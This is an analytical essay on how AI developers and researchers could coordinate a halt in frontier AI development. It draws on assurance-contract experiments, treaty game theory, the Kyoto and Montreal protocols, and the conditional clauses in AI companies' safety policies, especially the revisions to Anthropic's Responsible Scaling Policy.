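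Some differences from the experiments favour a halt. The students were anonymous strangers, while the heads of AI companies know one another, can talk for months and will meet again. But in the bonus experiments, every project was worth more to the group than it cost and every participant got some of the benefit, whereas some developers may think that a halt would do more harm than good. The experimenters also enforced the rules automatically, which no one can yet do for AI.

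Conditional cooperation may be the finding that transfers least well to AI companies, since it describes individuals spending their own money. A chief executive who wants to do their part still answers to shareholders and a board, who may not share that wish. Field evidence would help, but little exists for assurance contracts. *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* combines laboratory work with a pilot in which individuals paid for environmentally friendlier farming, which is still very different from rival companies giving up their main business.

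### The proposal for a researchers' walkout

Individual employees resemble the students in these experiments more closely than companies do. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, includes a draft pledge that would let researchers use an assurance contract without their employers. The draft does not specify the number of signatures needed at each frontier laboratory (N) or the number of months signers would stop for (K).

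Signers could take unpaid leave, strike against company policy, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposal provisionally counts seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It was partly inspired by a moratorium on "mirror life", in which synthetic biologists gave up research they had pioneered because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

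The organisers would begin with a survey to find out whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. If so, they would build a secure website that verified each signer's employer, kept the names secret and showed a running count for each laboratory, labelled only as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. They would publish the names once every laboratory had reached N.

This combination is a sensible way to reconcile secrecy with momentum, because a researcher can see support growing without revealing her own to her manager. But with the laboratories' names hidden, supporters who see that one laboratory is short of signatures can't tell which one it is, so they don't know where to recruit. Verification is also a weak point. By the proposal's own account, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and a leak would expose signatories to their managers, which the secrecy is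 supposed to prevent.

The condition is very demanding because it fails if even one of the seven laboratories falls short of N. If each has an 80% chance of reaching N, independently of the others, the chance that all seven do is 21%. If the two Chinese laboratories each have only a 20% chance, it drops to about 1%, whereas a pledge limited to the five American-owned laboratories would have a 33% chance. According to the proposal, Chinese researchers may face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, which raises the question of whether a version without them would be worthwhile. That version would be easier to activate, but Western researchers may be less willing to sign it if they expect Chinese laboratories to catch up.

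Researchers within each laboratory have an incentive to let others sign. If N is 50 and 60 colleagues would be willing to sign, ten can decline and the walkout would still happen. Those who take part may lose their pay or their jobs. The risk is greater for foreign researchers in the United States on visas such as the H-1B, who have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. The proposal allows signers to revoke the pledge if their circumstances change, and they would be most tempted to do so when the count is close to N and the walkout looks likely. A deadline after which nobody could withdraw would make the count more reliable, but it would probably also discourage some people from signing.

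Tabarrok's bonus, which signers receive if the pledge fails, doesn't fit this case very well. It would require sending money to people whose names must remain secret, and it wouldn't reduce their largest loss, which comes if the pledge succeeds. A fund that replaced lost wages and paid for legal and immigration advice during the walkout would reduce that loss. In the terms of his contract, the fund lowers the price *S* instead of adding a bonus *F*.

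A successful walkout would also not fully halt development, because only N employees per laboratory would stop, while their colleagues and the laboratories' computers carried on. One commenter on the proposal suggests that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The proposal's author replies that laboratories are generally thought to still need their researchers, but agrees that researchers may be losing this leverage. The more research AI models can do by themselves, the larger N would have to be.

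The author therefore also values the number of pledges as evidence. Many conditional pledges would show the public that many researchers were prepared to make a personal sacrifice, and would be stronger evidence of concern than another open letter. The author argues that a low number would show that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. But a low number would be ambiguous. Researchers might have refused because they consider their work safe, feared for their jobs, or saw that nobody else had signed. The survey could separate these explanations by asking researchers what they would do if their colleagues at every laboratory had already pledged.

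## Who has to join and what outsiders can do

If a halt requires every developer's signature, any one of them can block it or demand concessions for signing. A lower participation threshold lets the halt start sooner, but developers outside it can keep working until they catch up. Economists have studied the same trade-off in environmental treaties, which no country has to join.

### A coalition that holds together by itself

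Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, give the simplest form of the model. Several identical parties each choose whether to act. Acting costs a party *c* and gives every party a benefit *b*, including those that do nothing. Since *c* is larger than *b*, no party gains by acting alone.

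Suppose that ten developers can each halt, that a halt costs the developer 3.5, and that it brings all ten a benefit of 1.

| Developers that halt | Gain to each that halts | Gain to each that continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

The ten developers would gain the most in total if they all halted, but that coalition isn't stable. If one leaves, the other nine still gain 5.5 each by halting, so they keep halting, and the one that leaves gets 9 instead of 6.5. Another can then leave and get 8 instead of 5.5. Developers keep leaving until four remain. If one of those four left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by halting, so they would resume development and the one that left would gain nothing. All four therefore stay. No outsider wants to join them, because its gain would fall from 4 to 1.5.

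The size of the stable coalition is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number, which here is four. If four developers halt, the ten gain a total of 26, compared with 65 if all ten halt.

A contract that needs all ten signatures does not solve this, because each signature is decisive only if the others would keep developing without it. Suppose nine have signed and the tenth refuses. Under the contract, the nine must go on developing and gain nothing. They would do better to write a new contract for nine and gain 5.5 each, and the tenth refuses because it expects them to. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore counts a threat as credible only if those who have to carry it out would not prefer to renegotiate. In the example, a threat to abandon the halt when one member leaves is credible only in a coalition of four.

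The model also predicts that cooperation will be widest when there is least to gain from it. If halting costs only 1.5, two developers halt, and the ten together gain 17 out of a possible 85. If it costs 9.5, all ten halt but together gain only 5. The number of developers doesn't affect how many halt unless it is smaller than the coalition. With five developers and the original cost of 3.5, four halt and the fifth carries on. Having few frontier AI developers is therefore not enough to get all of them to halt.

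Barrett argues that once a treaty can deter countries from staying out, it needs no further measures to make members comply, because the worst a cheating member can do is act as if it had left. McEvoy and Stranlund reply that this holds only if members can detect cheating. In their version, members pay for an inspectorate, and the coalition must be larger to justify the expense. In the example, if inspection costs each member 1, the stable coalition grows from four members to five. The cost of inspection means fewer agreements are worth forming, but those that do form have more members.

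### How an AI halt differs from the model

A threshold that only counts signatures ignores differences between the signatories. A halt by the company with the best model affects the frontier at once, whereas a halt by a company a year behind has no effect on it until that company would have caught up. The cost of halting also varies among companies and among governments. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, so a halt would cost the United States far more than a country with no large AI companies.

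In the model, the benefit of a partial coalition also lasts as long as the coalition does, but in AI the benefit ends once an outsider catches up.

A single outsider may be enough to cause a catastrophe, which makes a halt more fragile but a demand for unanimity more credible. Suppose that each of the ten developers gives up 3.5 by halting, and gains 10 if all of them halt but nothing if even one continues. If one refuses to sign, the other nine would each lose 3.5 by halting without it, so they really would abandon the agreement. The refuser would then get 0 instead of a net 6.5, so it has no reason to hold out if it believes the danger is real.

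Most actual cases lie in between. If the only outsider is two years behind, the members have good reason to halt without it, and it can free-ride for much of that time. If it is two months behind, there is little for it to free-ride on. A sensible threshold therefore includes every developer close enough to undermine the halt and leaves out the rest.

### What thresholds did in three treaties

| Treaty | What had to happen before it took effect | Result |
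|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All 44 states on a list had to ratify | Not in force after thirty years |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties had to ratify, including developed countries with more than 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | In force after seven years, with weak limits and without the United States |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties with two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had to ratify | In force after about fifteen months, and later universal |

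The test-ban treaty's list consists of states that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. More than 170 countries have ratified the treaty, but eight on the list never have and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, so the treaty has not taken legal effect. The United States and China signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. During the negotiations, India objected to the rule that every listed state must ratify, because it made the treaty depend on India, which had said it would stay out. Informal restraint has still achieved much of the treaty's purpose. Most nuclear powers stopped testing, and between 1999 and 2024 only North Korea openly exploded a nuclear device.

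#### Russia's price for Kyoto

Kyoto's drafters had avoided giving any one country a veto. The United States produced about 36% of the developed countries' 1990 emissions and Russia about 17%, so the others could reach the 55% threshold if either country stayed out, but not if both did. Russia's ratification therefore became essential when President Bush withdrew American support in 2001, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* explains.

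Russia used this position to get better terms for joining the World Trade Organization. In April 2004, the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, proposed that Russia commit to raising its domestic gas prices by about 20% a year for five or six years, as the European Union (EU) wanted. According to the environmental group Bellona, President Putin agreed the following month to secure ratification of the Kyoto Protocol in exchange for the EU's support for Russian membership. Down To Earth's *Who's afraid of the Kyoto Protocol?* reports that the EU dropped its demand for higher energy prices. Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol* concludes that Putin had correctly judged that Europe wanted the treaty more than he did.

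Russia gave up very little in return. Kyoto allowed it to emit as much as in 1990, but by 2005 its emissions were nearly 29% below that level, according to figures in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Canada and Japan would not ratify until they had obtained generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. An AI developer whose participation was essential could bargain in the same way. It might sign a six-month halt only if the terms let it finish its current training run, or offer to stop training when it had no run planned.

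#### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It started with 24 countries. Every UN member eventually ratified it, and the global phase-out of CFCs was complete by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

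The Montreal Protocol bars its members from trading the controlled chemicals, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. This ban made staying out expensive. Members also had an interest in enforcing it, because production might otherwise have moved abroad. Barrett reports that they never had to impose it, since the threat was enough. Poorer countries received longer deadlines, and a fund paid for by rich countries covered their costs. Contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007.

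The low threshold was only part of the reason for this. Industrial countries gained so much from protecting the ozone layer that each would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did, and the chemicals' manufacturers were well placed to sell the replacements. The members also had years to attract outsiders, while an AI halt that started with a low threshold might have only months.

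Kyoto, by contrast, had no penalty for staying out. Europe repeatedly tried to draw others in with conditional offers. In 1992, it proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that other rich countries adopt one too, and dropped it when they refused. Before Kyoto, it offered a 15% cut in emissions if others matched it, and settled for 8%. Neither offer changed what the other countries wanted. A conditional promise to halt would probably not sway a developer that prefers to race, either.

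### Whom a halt would need in late 2026

*An easy coordination problem*, an online essay, argues that very few people would have to agree to a pause. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a great danger, and the essay argues that probably nothing could stop them if they decided to pause together. The only other person it considers essential is China's leader, whom the four could also approach.

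The number of people is indeed small, but this list omits Meta, whose Muse Spark model ranked fourth on one general index in April. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), Altman, Musk, Hassabis, Amodei and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all say they support slowing down, though they disagree about how. Nobody from Meta is among them. China's leader would also have to get several companies to comply, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models.

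Who has to join a halt depends on how long it is meant to last. The table combines the gaps discussed earlier with an estimate from David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models. He told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Who halts | Nearest outsiders | Time before an outsider reaches the present frontier |
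|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's company | Probably a few months |
| Those five American developers | Chinese developers and the Emirati institute | About six months to a year |
| The five and the main Chinese developers | The Emirati institute and other smaller developers | At least six months if Bellamy is right, probably longer |

These figures are rough. Followers may need longer once they have no newer model to copy, particularly in the last row, where both American and Chinese developers would have stopped publishing better models. Every outsider would also need longer to reach the danger level if it is well above the present frontier.

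An outsider that matters little at first may become essential as a halt goes on. The five American developers might be enough for a short halt, but anything much longer than six months needs the Chinese developers too. The Emirati institute probably isn't needed for a three-month halt, but a two-year halt would have to account for it. A halt of several years also needs a way to deal with companies that aren't yet near the frontier.

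#### Writing the threshold

A rule based on computing power, like Kyoto's rule on emissions, would be a poor way to choose the members. ChinaTalk estimates that the leading American laboratories have sixteen times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, or 94% of the combined total. A threshold of 90% would therefore let a halt begin without any Chinese developer. It would also let any American company with more than a tenth of the total block the halt, even if its models were mediocre.

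A list of names avoids this problem but soon goes out of date. The test-ban treaty still depends on a list from 1996. An AI agreement could instead include any developer whose best model is within, say, nine months of the frontier. An independent body could update the list every quarter. Developers would argue about how to measure the gap, and some might hide their best models to stay off the list.

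The organiser could also set one threshold for starting the halt and a higher one for continuing it. Suppose the five American developers stop for four months, and the halt then lapses unless the main Chinese developers have joined. If the Chinese developers are seven months behind and keep their present speed, the Americans resume with a lead of about three months. Under this arrangement, no single Chinese company can veto the start, and the Americans limit how much of their lead they can lose. But a Chinese developer that wants to catch up has an incentive to negotiate slowly for four months and then refuse. A shorter first stage would reduce the gain from stalling, but might not leave enough time for an honest negotiation.

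### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make it harder to say who the outsiders are. A company outside the halt that keeps a new model to itself gives the members one competitor to worry about, but if it publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further. The company cannot take the weights back, even if it later joins the halt.

Longpre estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by three to six months. That lag is a better guide to how long a partial halt could keep a capability from the public than the gap between any two companies is. A company that publishes its weights may therefore be an essential member even if it earns little money and has a small market share.

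The terms would also have to cover what members publish. A developer could stop all training and still help outsiders by releasing the weights of a finished model. Outsiders could then skip the expensive pretraining and use their chips for reinforcement learning. A ban on such releases during the halt would prevent this. However, it would mainly affect companies whose business depends on openness, which may already suspect that the halt favours their closed competitors.

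### Holding outsiders back

The closest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade ban would be a ban on selling advanced chips to developers outside the halt. The threat is somewhat credible because members would want to slow down anyone catching up with them. Very few companies can design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them, and most of these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. A small group of governments could therefore enforce a ban if they were willing to give up the sales.

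The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. A country could escape the Montreal ban by joining the treaty, but a Chinese developer that stopped training tomorrow would still face the American restrictions. These restrictions may slow the developer down, and so lengthen the time that a partial halt can last, but they give it no reason to join.

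To give developers an incentive to join, the members would have to offer them chips. This is risky because chips sold for serving customers can also train models if the halt breaks down. The members might limit sales to what inspectors could monitor, but a developer would then weigh a limited, revocable supply against the chips it could get without joining, including any its own country could make. Export controls also don't affect the chips that outsiders already own.

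Linking trade to a halt might not persuade every country to join, even if the link is well designed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that such a link at best creates a coordination game. Exclusion hurts a country only if enough of its important trading partners are already members, so each country's decision to join depends on what it expects the others to do. The number of members needed could be small for a restriction on chips, but would have to be much larger for a broader trade ban.

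Barrett warns that harsher punishments are usually less credible, because they also hurt those who impose them. Outsiders may also consider the punishments illegitimate and retaliate. A ban by five American companies and their government would look to many countries like an attempt to protect an American lead, especially if those countries had no say in deciding how much AI development was too dangerous.

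Protecting model weights against theft is less provocative than restricting chips, because outsiders have no right to the weights. It may also matter more in the short run. A theft can close the gap between members and outsiders at once, so a halt that begins before members can protect their weights could end much sooner than published estimates of the gap suggest. Limits on distillation also help preserve the gap, but only against developers that rely on copying members' models.

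### Bringing outsiders in

Payments can in principle enlarge Barrett's coalition. If an outsider joins the original four in the example above, its gain falls from 4 to 1.5, but its halt brings each of the four an extra 1. If each of them then pays the new member 0.7, all five are better off. The new member ends up with 4.3 instead of 4, and each of the others with 0.8 instead of 0.5.

However, each of the original four is more tempted to leave. If one left, the remaining four would still gain by halting, and the one that left would get 4 instead of 0.8. The payments therefore work only if the original members cannot easily withdraw. They also reward developers for staying out until someone pays them to join, as Russia's bargaining over the Kyoto Protocol illustrates.

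Incentives to join need not be money. *Earth stewardship* describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for countries that cut emissions to give one another trade benefits unavailable to outsiders. Members of an AI halt could similarly offer access to their best existing models at a low price, along with safety research and help with security. A country that wants AI mainly for its hospitals or factories might accept this instead of training its own frontier model. A government that wants military power or independence from American companies probably would not, since its suppliers could later cut it off.

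Smaller developers' more basic objection is that a freeze keeps them behind. Bellamy argues that whoever has the strongest model when the freeze begins would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, told NPR that a "privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy", because it would lock in the advantages of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. These companies have a commercial interest in saying so, but their argument could still be right. A developer that would have to stay six months behind for as long as the halt lasted also has much less reason to sign than the leader.

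One answer is to set a ceiling on capability instead of stopping every developer at its current level. The leaders would stop at once, while a developer six months behind could continue until it reached the same level. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave poorer countries easier limits at first but required them to reach the same end point. A ceiling would make it easier for Bellamy's institute or a Chinese developer to join. But the leaders would lose their advantage, and more companies would have a model that a short burst of secret training could make dangerous. Inspectors would have to watch all of them and would need a reliable way to tell when each had reached the ceiling.

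## Conditional clauses in developers' own policies

No group of frontier developers has yet agreed on a participation threshold for a halt, but several companies have added clauses to their own safety policies that depend on what their rivals do, which they can do without negotiating. In some of these clauses, the company commits to restraint if its rivals are also careful, and in others it reserves the right to relax its safeguards if they are not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has contained both kinds at different times.

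### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), packages of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the policy's central promise, a unilateral commitment to stop scaling or hold back releases if Anthropic became able to build more capable models before it had the safeguards they required.

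Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not provide at once. It would first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the concern was theft, delete the weights. It would also compare any model in pretraining with the one that needed protection. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause its training until ASL-3 security was in place.

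Even early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) made exceptions for what rivals might do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened this exception in 2024. By version 2.2, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

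Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. The company cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

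Version 3.0 therefore separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, but says it "cannot commit to following" that recommendation alone.

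The collective-action argument is the replacement argument applied to a company's own rules, and it has the same limit. It is a reason to avoid a halt that outlasts the developer's lead, but gives little reason to drop a promise of shorter pauses. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period or for as long as it stayed ahead. One of the new clauses keeps something like a promise to pause while ahead, but only for very advanced models.

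Williams and Freund describe the revision as a change in Anthropic's starting point. The company previously began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. In the terms of the first section, it has moved from "we will stop, but we may continue if our rivals continue" towards "we will stop if our rivals stop".

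The old promise was weaker than this comparison suggests. The exception would have applied if a careless rival was merely on track to pass a threshold, so in a close race Anthropic could have continued without pausing. But it would have had to identify such a rival and admit that AI had become dangerous, whereas version 3.0 requires no delay until someone can show that the conditions for one are met.

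### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, lists the company's promises about competitors in an appendix. It keeps the three scenarios of version 3.0 unchanged. Two concern *highly capable* models, meaning models that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

A model can cross this threshold in two ways. Anthropic may find that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Alternatively, AI progress may double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, with signs of further acceleration. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally improve AI each year as much as a ninefold increase in computing power alone would, doubling the speed would fit two years of progress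 into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. The two clauses that can require a delay apply only if Anthropic has a model that crosses this very high threshold or is about to develop one.

| Scenario | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty | How the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | It has the argument, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
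| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon develop one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying development and deployment as needed | It matches them, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | No end stated, but presumably when Anthropic has matched it |

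**The lead clause** is a promise to burn a lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, but it never requires Anthropic to fall behind its rivals. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and considers a lead of less than one month insignificant. If it stops completely and its rivals continue at the same pace, the duty ends after two months, whether or not the model is safe by then.

This duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about every competitor, which is hard to get because rivals often keep their best models internal for months. It ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. The policy doesn't give a figure for "significant" or "soon", so a company that wanted to resume could fairly easily persuade itself that a competitor was catching up.

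The appendix contains no commitment by Anthropic to halt if other developers halt. The matching clause concerns safeguards, so a rival that simply stopped work would not activate it. If every other developer halted before reaching the threshold, none of them would have a highly capable model or be about to build one, and Anthropic would have no safeguards to match. If Anthropic was itself about to build such a model, the lead clause would require it to delay until it could argue that the model was safe. But if it was also still well short of the threshold, it could keep working.

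Anthropic would have to match its rivals' "overall risk reduction posture", which it would estimate as best it could from outside. Two companies could each believe they had matched the other even if one was much less careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a scenario applies. It hopes developers will help by demonstrating their safety measures in ways others can check.

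**The upgrade clause** covers single safeguards and applies at any level of capability. For example, if OpenAI found a cheap and much better way to detect users trying to build weapons, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to match it. Williams and Freund welcome this clause as support for a "race to the top". But the clause does little to bring about a halt, because it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything, and the best safeguards may cost more than it allows.

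### A close race with one careless rival

The next table assumes that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and can't yet make a strong argument that it is safe. The right-hand column also assumes that at least one rival has a highly capable model or soon will. A "careful" developer is one that can make a strong argument that its model is safe.

| Rivals | Anthropic clearly ahead | Anthropic level or behind |
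|---|---|---|
| All careful | Delay while the lead lasts | Delay until it matches them |
| All careless | Delay while the lead lasts | No duty to delay |
| Some careful, some careless | Delay while the lead lasts | No duty to delay |
| Unknown | Delay while the lead lasts | No duty to delay |

If Anthropic doesn't know whether it is ahead, the right-hand column applies, because the lead clause requires clear evidence. In some of these cases, the upgrade clause may also require Anthropic to copy a careful rival's safeguards, but not to wait for them.

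The third row of the right-hand column seems the most likely case, because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and it would be surprising if all of them were demonstrably safe at this stage. Suppose Anthropic is level with a careful rival, B, while a third company, C, is three months behind and careless. The lead clause doesn't apply because B is level. If three months counts as "soon", the matching clause doesn't apply either, because C is not careful. C's carelessness therefore frees Anthropic from any duty to delay, and also frees B if B has adopted the same policy.

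Yet Anthropic and B could both stop for almost three months without C overtaking them. The clauses don't require this because Anthropic measures its lead against every competitor, including one willing to stop. If it measured its lead only against careless competitors, both companies would have to delay until C was close. This would require some assurance that B was careful, but the matching clause already requires that.

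The outcome also depends on what "soon" means. If it covers only the next two months, C doesn't count, so Anthropic must match B's safeguards and delay if it can't. If it covers a year, a careless company well behind the frontier is enough to remove that duty.

Anthropic has other obligations in a close race. It must publish a *Risk Report*, an assessment of the danger from its models, every three to six months. If it considers the danger from the industry's models high but justifies continuing partly by the danger from competitors, it must describe how those competitors compare and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the official responsible for the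 policy can approve it.

These rules make it harder for Anthropic to continue quietly, but they only require it to explain itself where it previously had to stop. Outside reviewers must examine the report only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information needed to judge the risk. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, so the company may already have decided by the time they publish.

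In version 3.1, from 2 April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment even outside the three scenarios. It described that version's changes as mostly clarifications. The added clause allows a pause in the close race with a careless rival but doesn't require one. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining in November seems to fall under this clause, since Amodei attributed it to the company's own standards and not to a competitor's conduct.

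### Other promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It left the details to individual agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

OpenAI's charter clause applies when the company making the promise is behind, a case that Anthropic's lead clause doesn't cover. It could also reduce the pressure on the leader by leaving it with one fewer competitor. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival was value-aligned, and few companies are likely to reach that conclusion about a competitor that is ahead of them. The promise also doesn't require the leading project to slow down, and OpenAI's help might speed it up.

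In the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause applies only after a release, which outsiders can see, whereas a former footnote in Anthropic's policy could apply earlier, when a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

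Google DeepMind argues in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers provide similar protection. It says that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether they do.

Anthropic came closest to a conditional commitment to halt in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where it said it expects to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do so. Unlike the lead and matching clauses, this statement is directly about halting and can apply before any model is close to automating research. But an expectation is weaker than a promise, and Anthropic can still decide which developers are near the frontier and what counts as verification. Amodei has since called a pause undesirable, which makes it less clear that the company would follow through.

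| Clause | What activates it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | A careful project is close to building AGI first | Promises restraint: OpenAI stops competing and helps |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Permits relaxation |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protocols | Permits relaxation |
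| Anthropic's footnote, 2025 (since removed) | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Permitted relaxation |
| Anthropic's lead and matching clauses, 2026 | Anthropic is clearly ahead, or all relevant rivals are careful | Promises restraint, including delay |
| Anthropic's upgrade clause, 2026 | A rival has a better and affordable safeguard | Promises effort but no delay |
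| Anthropic's June 2026 statement | Others near the frontier verifiably slow or pause | Predicts restraint |

Clauses that permit relaxation may make a company willing to adopt stricter rules at the outset, because it knows it can respond to a reckless rival. But the clauses can also spread one company's carelessness. Suppose three developers keep to a high standard until a fourth releases a dangerous model without safeguards. Each of the three may judge correctly that relaxing its own rules would add little to the danger the fourth has already created. If all three relax, though, the small increases add up, and any later developer can point to four lax companies instead of one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent this only if each company considered how the others might respond to its own change.

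A promise by Anthropic to stop when others near the frontier stop could also extend a halt by Google and OpenAI to a third company. But if all three adopt the wording of the June statement, each can wait for the others to stop first.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic. He says he wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, give regulators tested rules to copy, and build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of his main aims. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. But he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression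 that it had bound itself to pause.

Mowshowitz reproduces a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. According to Mowshowitz, people relied on such assurances, and Anthropic benefited from their trust. Hubinger replies that he meant only that the policy stated clear limits, not that Anthropic would never change them. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff presented the commitments as much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this deserves criticism.

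The wording of version 2.2 partly supports both sides. Anthropic reserved the right to change the policy with its board's approval. But the footnote about competitors described a specific situation, in which a careless rival had passed a threshold or was about to. Anthropic did not claim in version 3.0 that this had happened, and Karnofsky says that high present risk was not the reason for the revision. The company therefore used its general power to amend the policy, a power that did not depend on what competitors had done. Anyone who had read the footnote as the only way Anthropic could release itself from its commitments had reason to feel misled.

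The critics disagree with Karnofsky less than their tone suggests about whether Anthropic should have kept the promise. Mowshowitz thinks that if the company wasn't going to keep its word, it was right to admit this in advance. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should have abandoned it, but that it should still answer for breaking a promise.

Karnofsky's case against the old policy rests mainly on its security requirements. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years the policy would require the company to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to do that so quickly without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

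He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models added little to the danger from weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that they added much. A company that stopped development in this zone might appear to be raising a false alarm.

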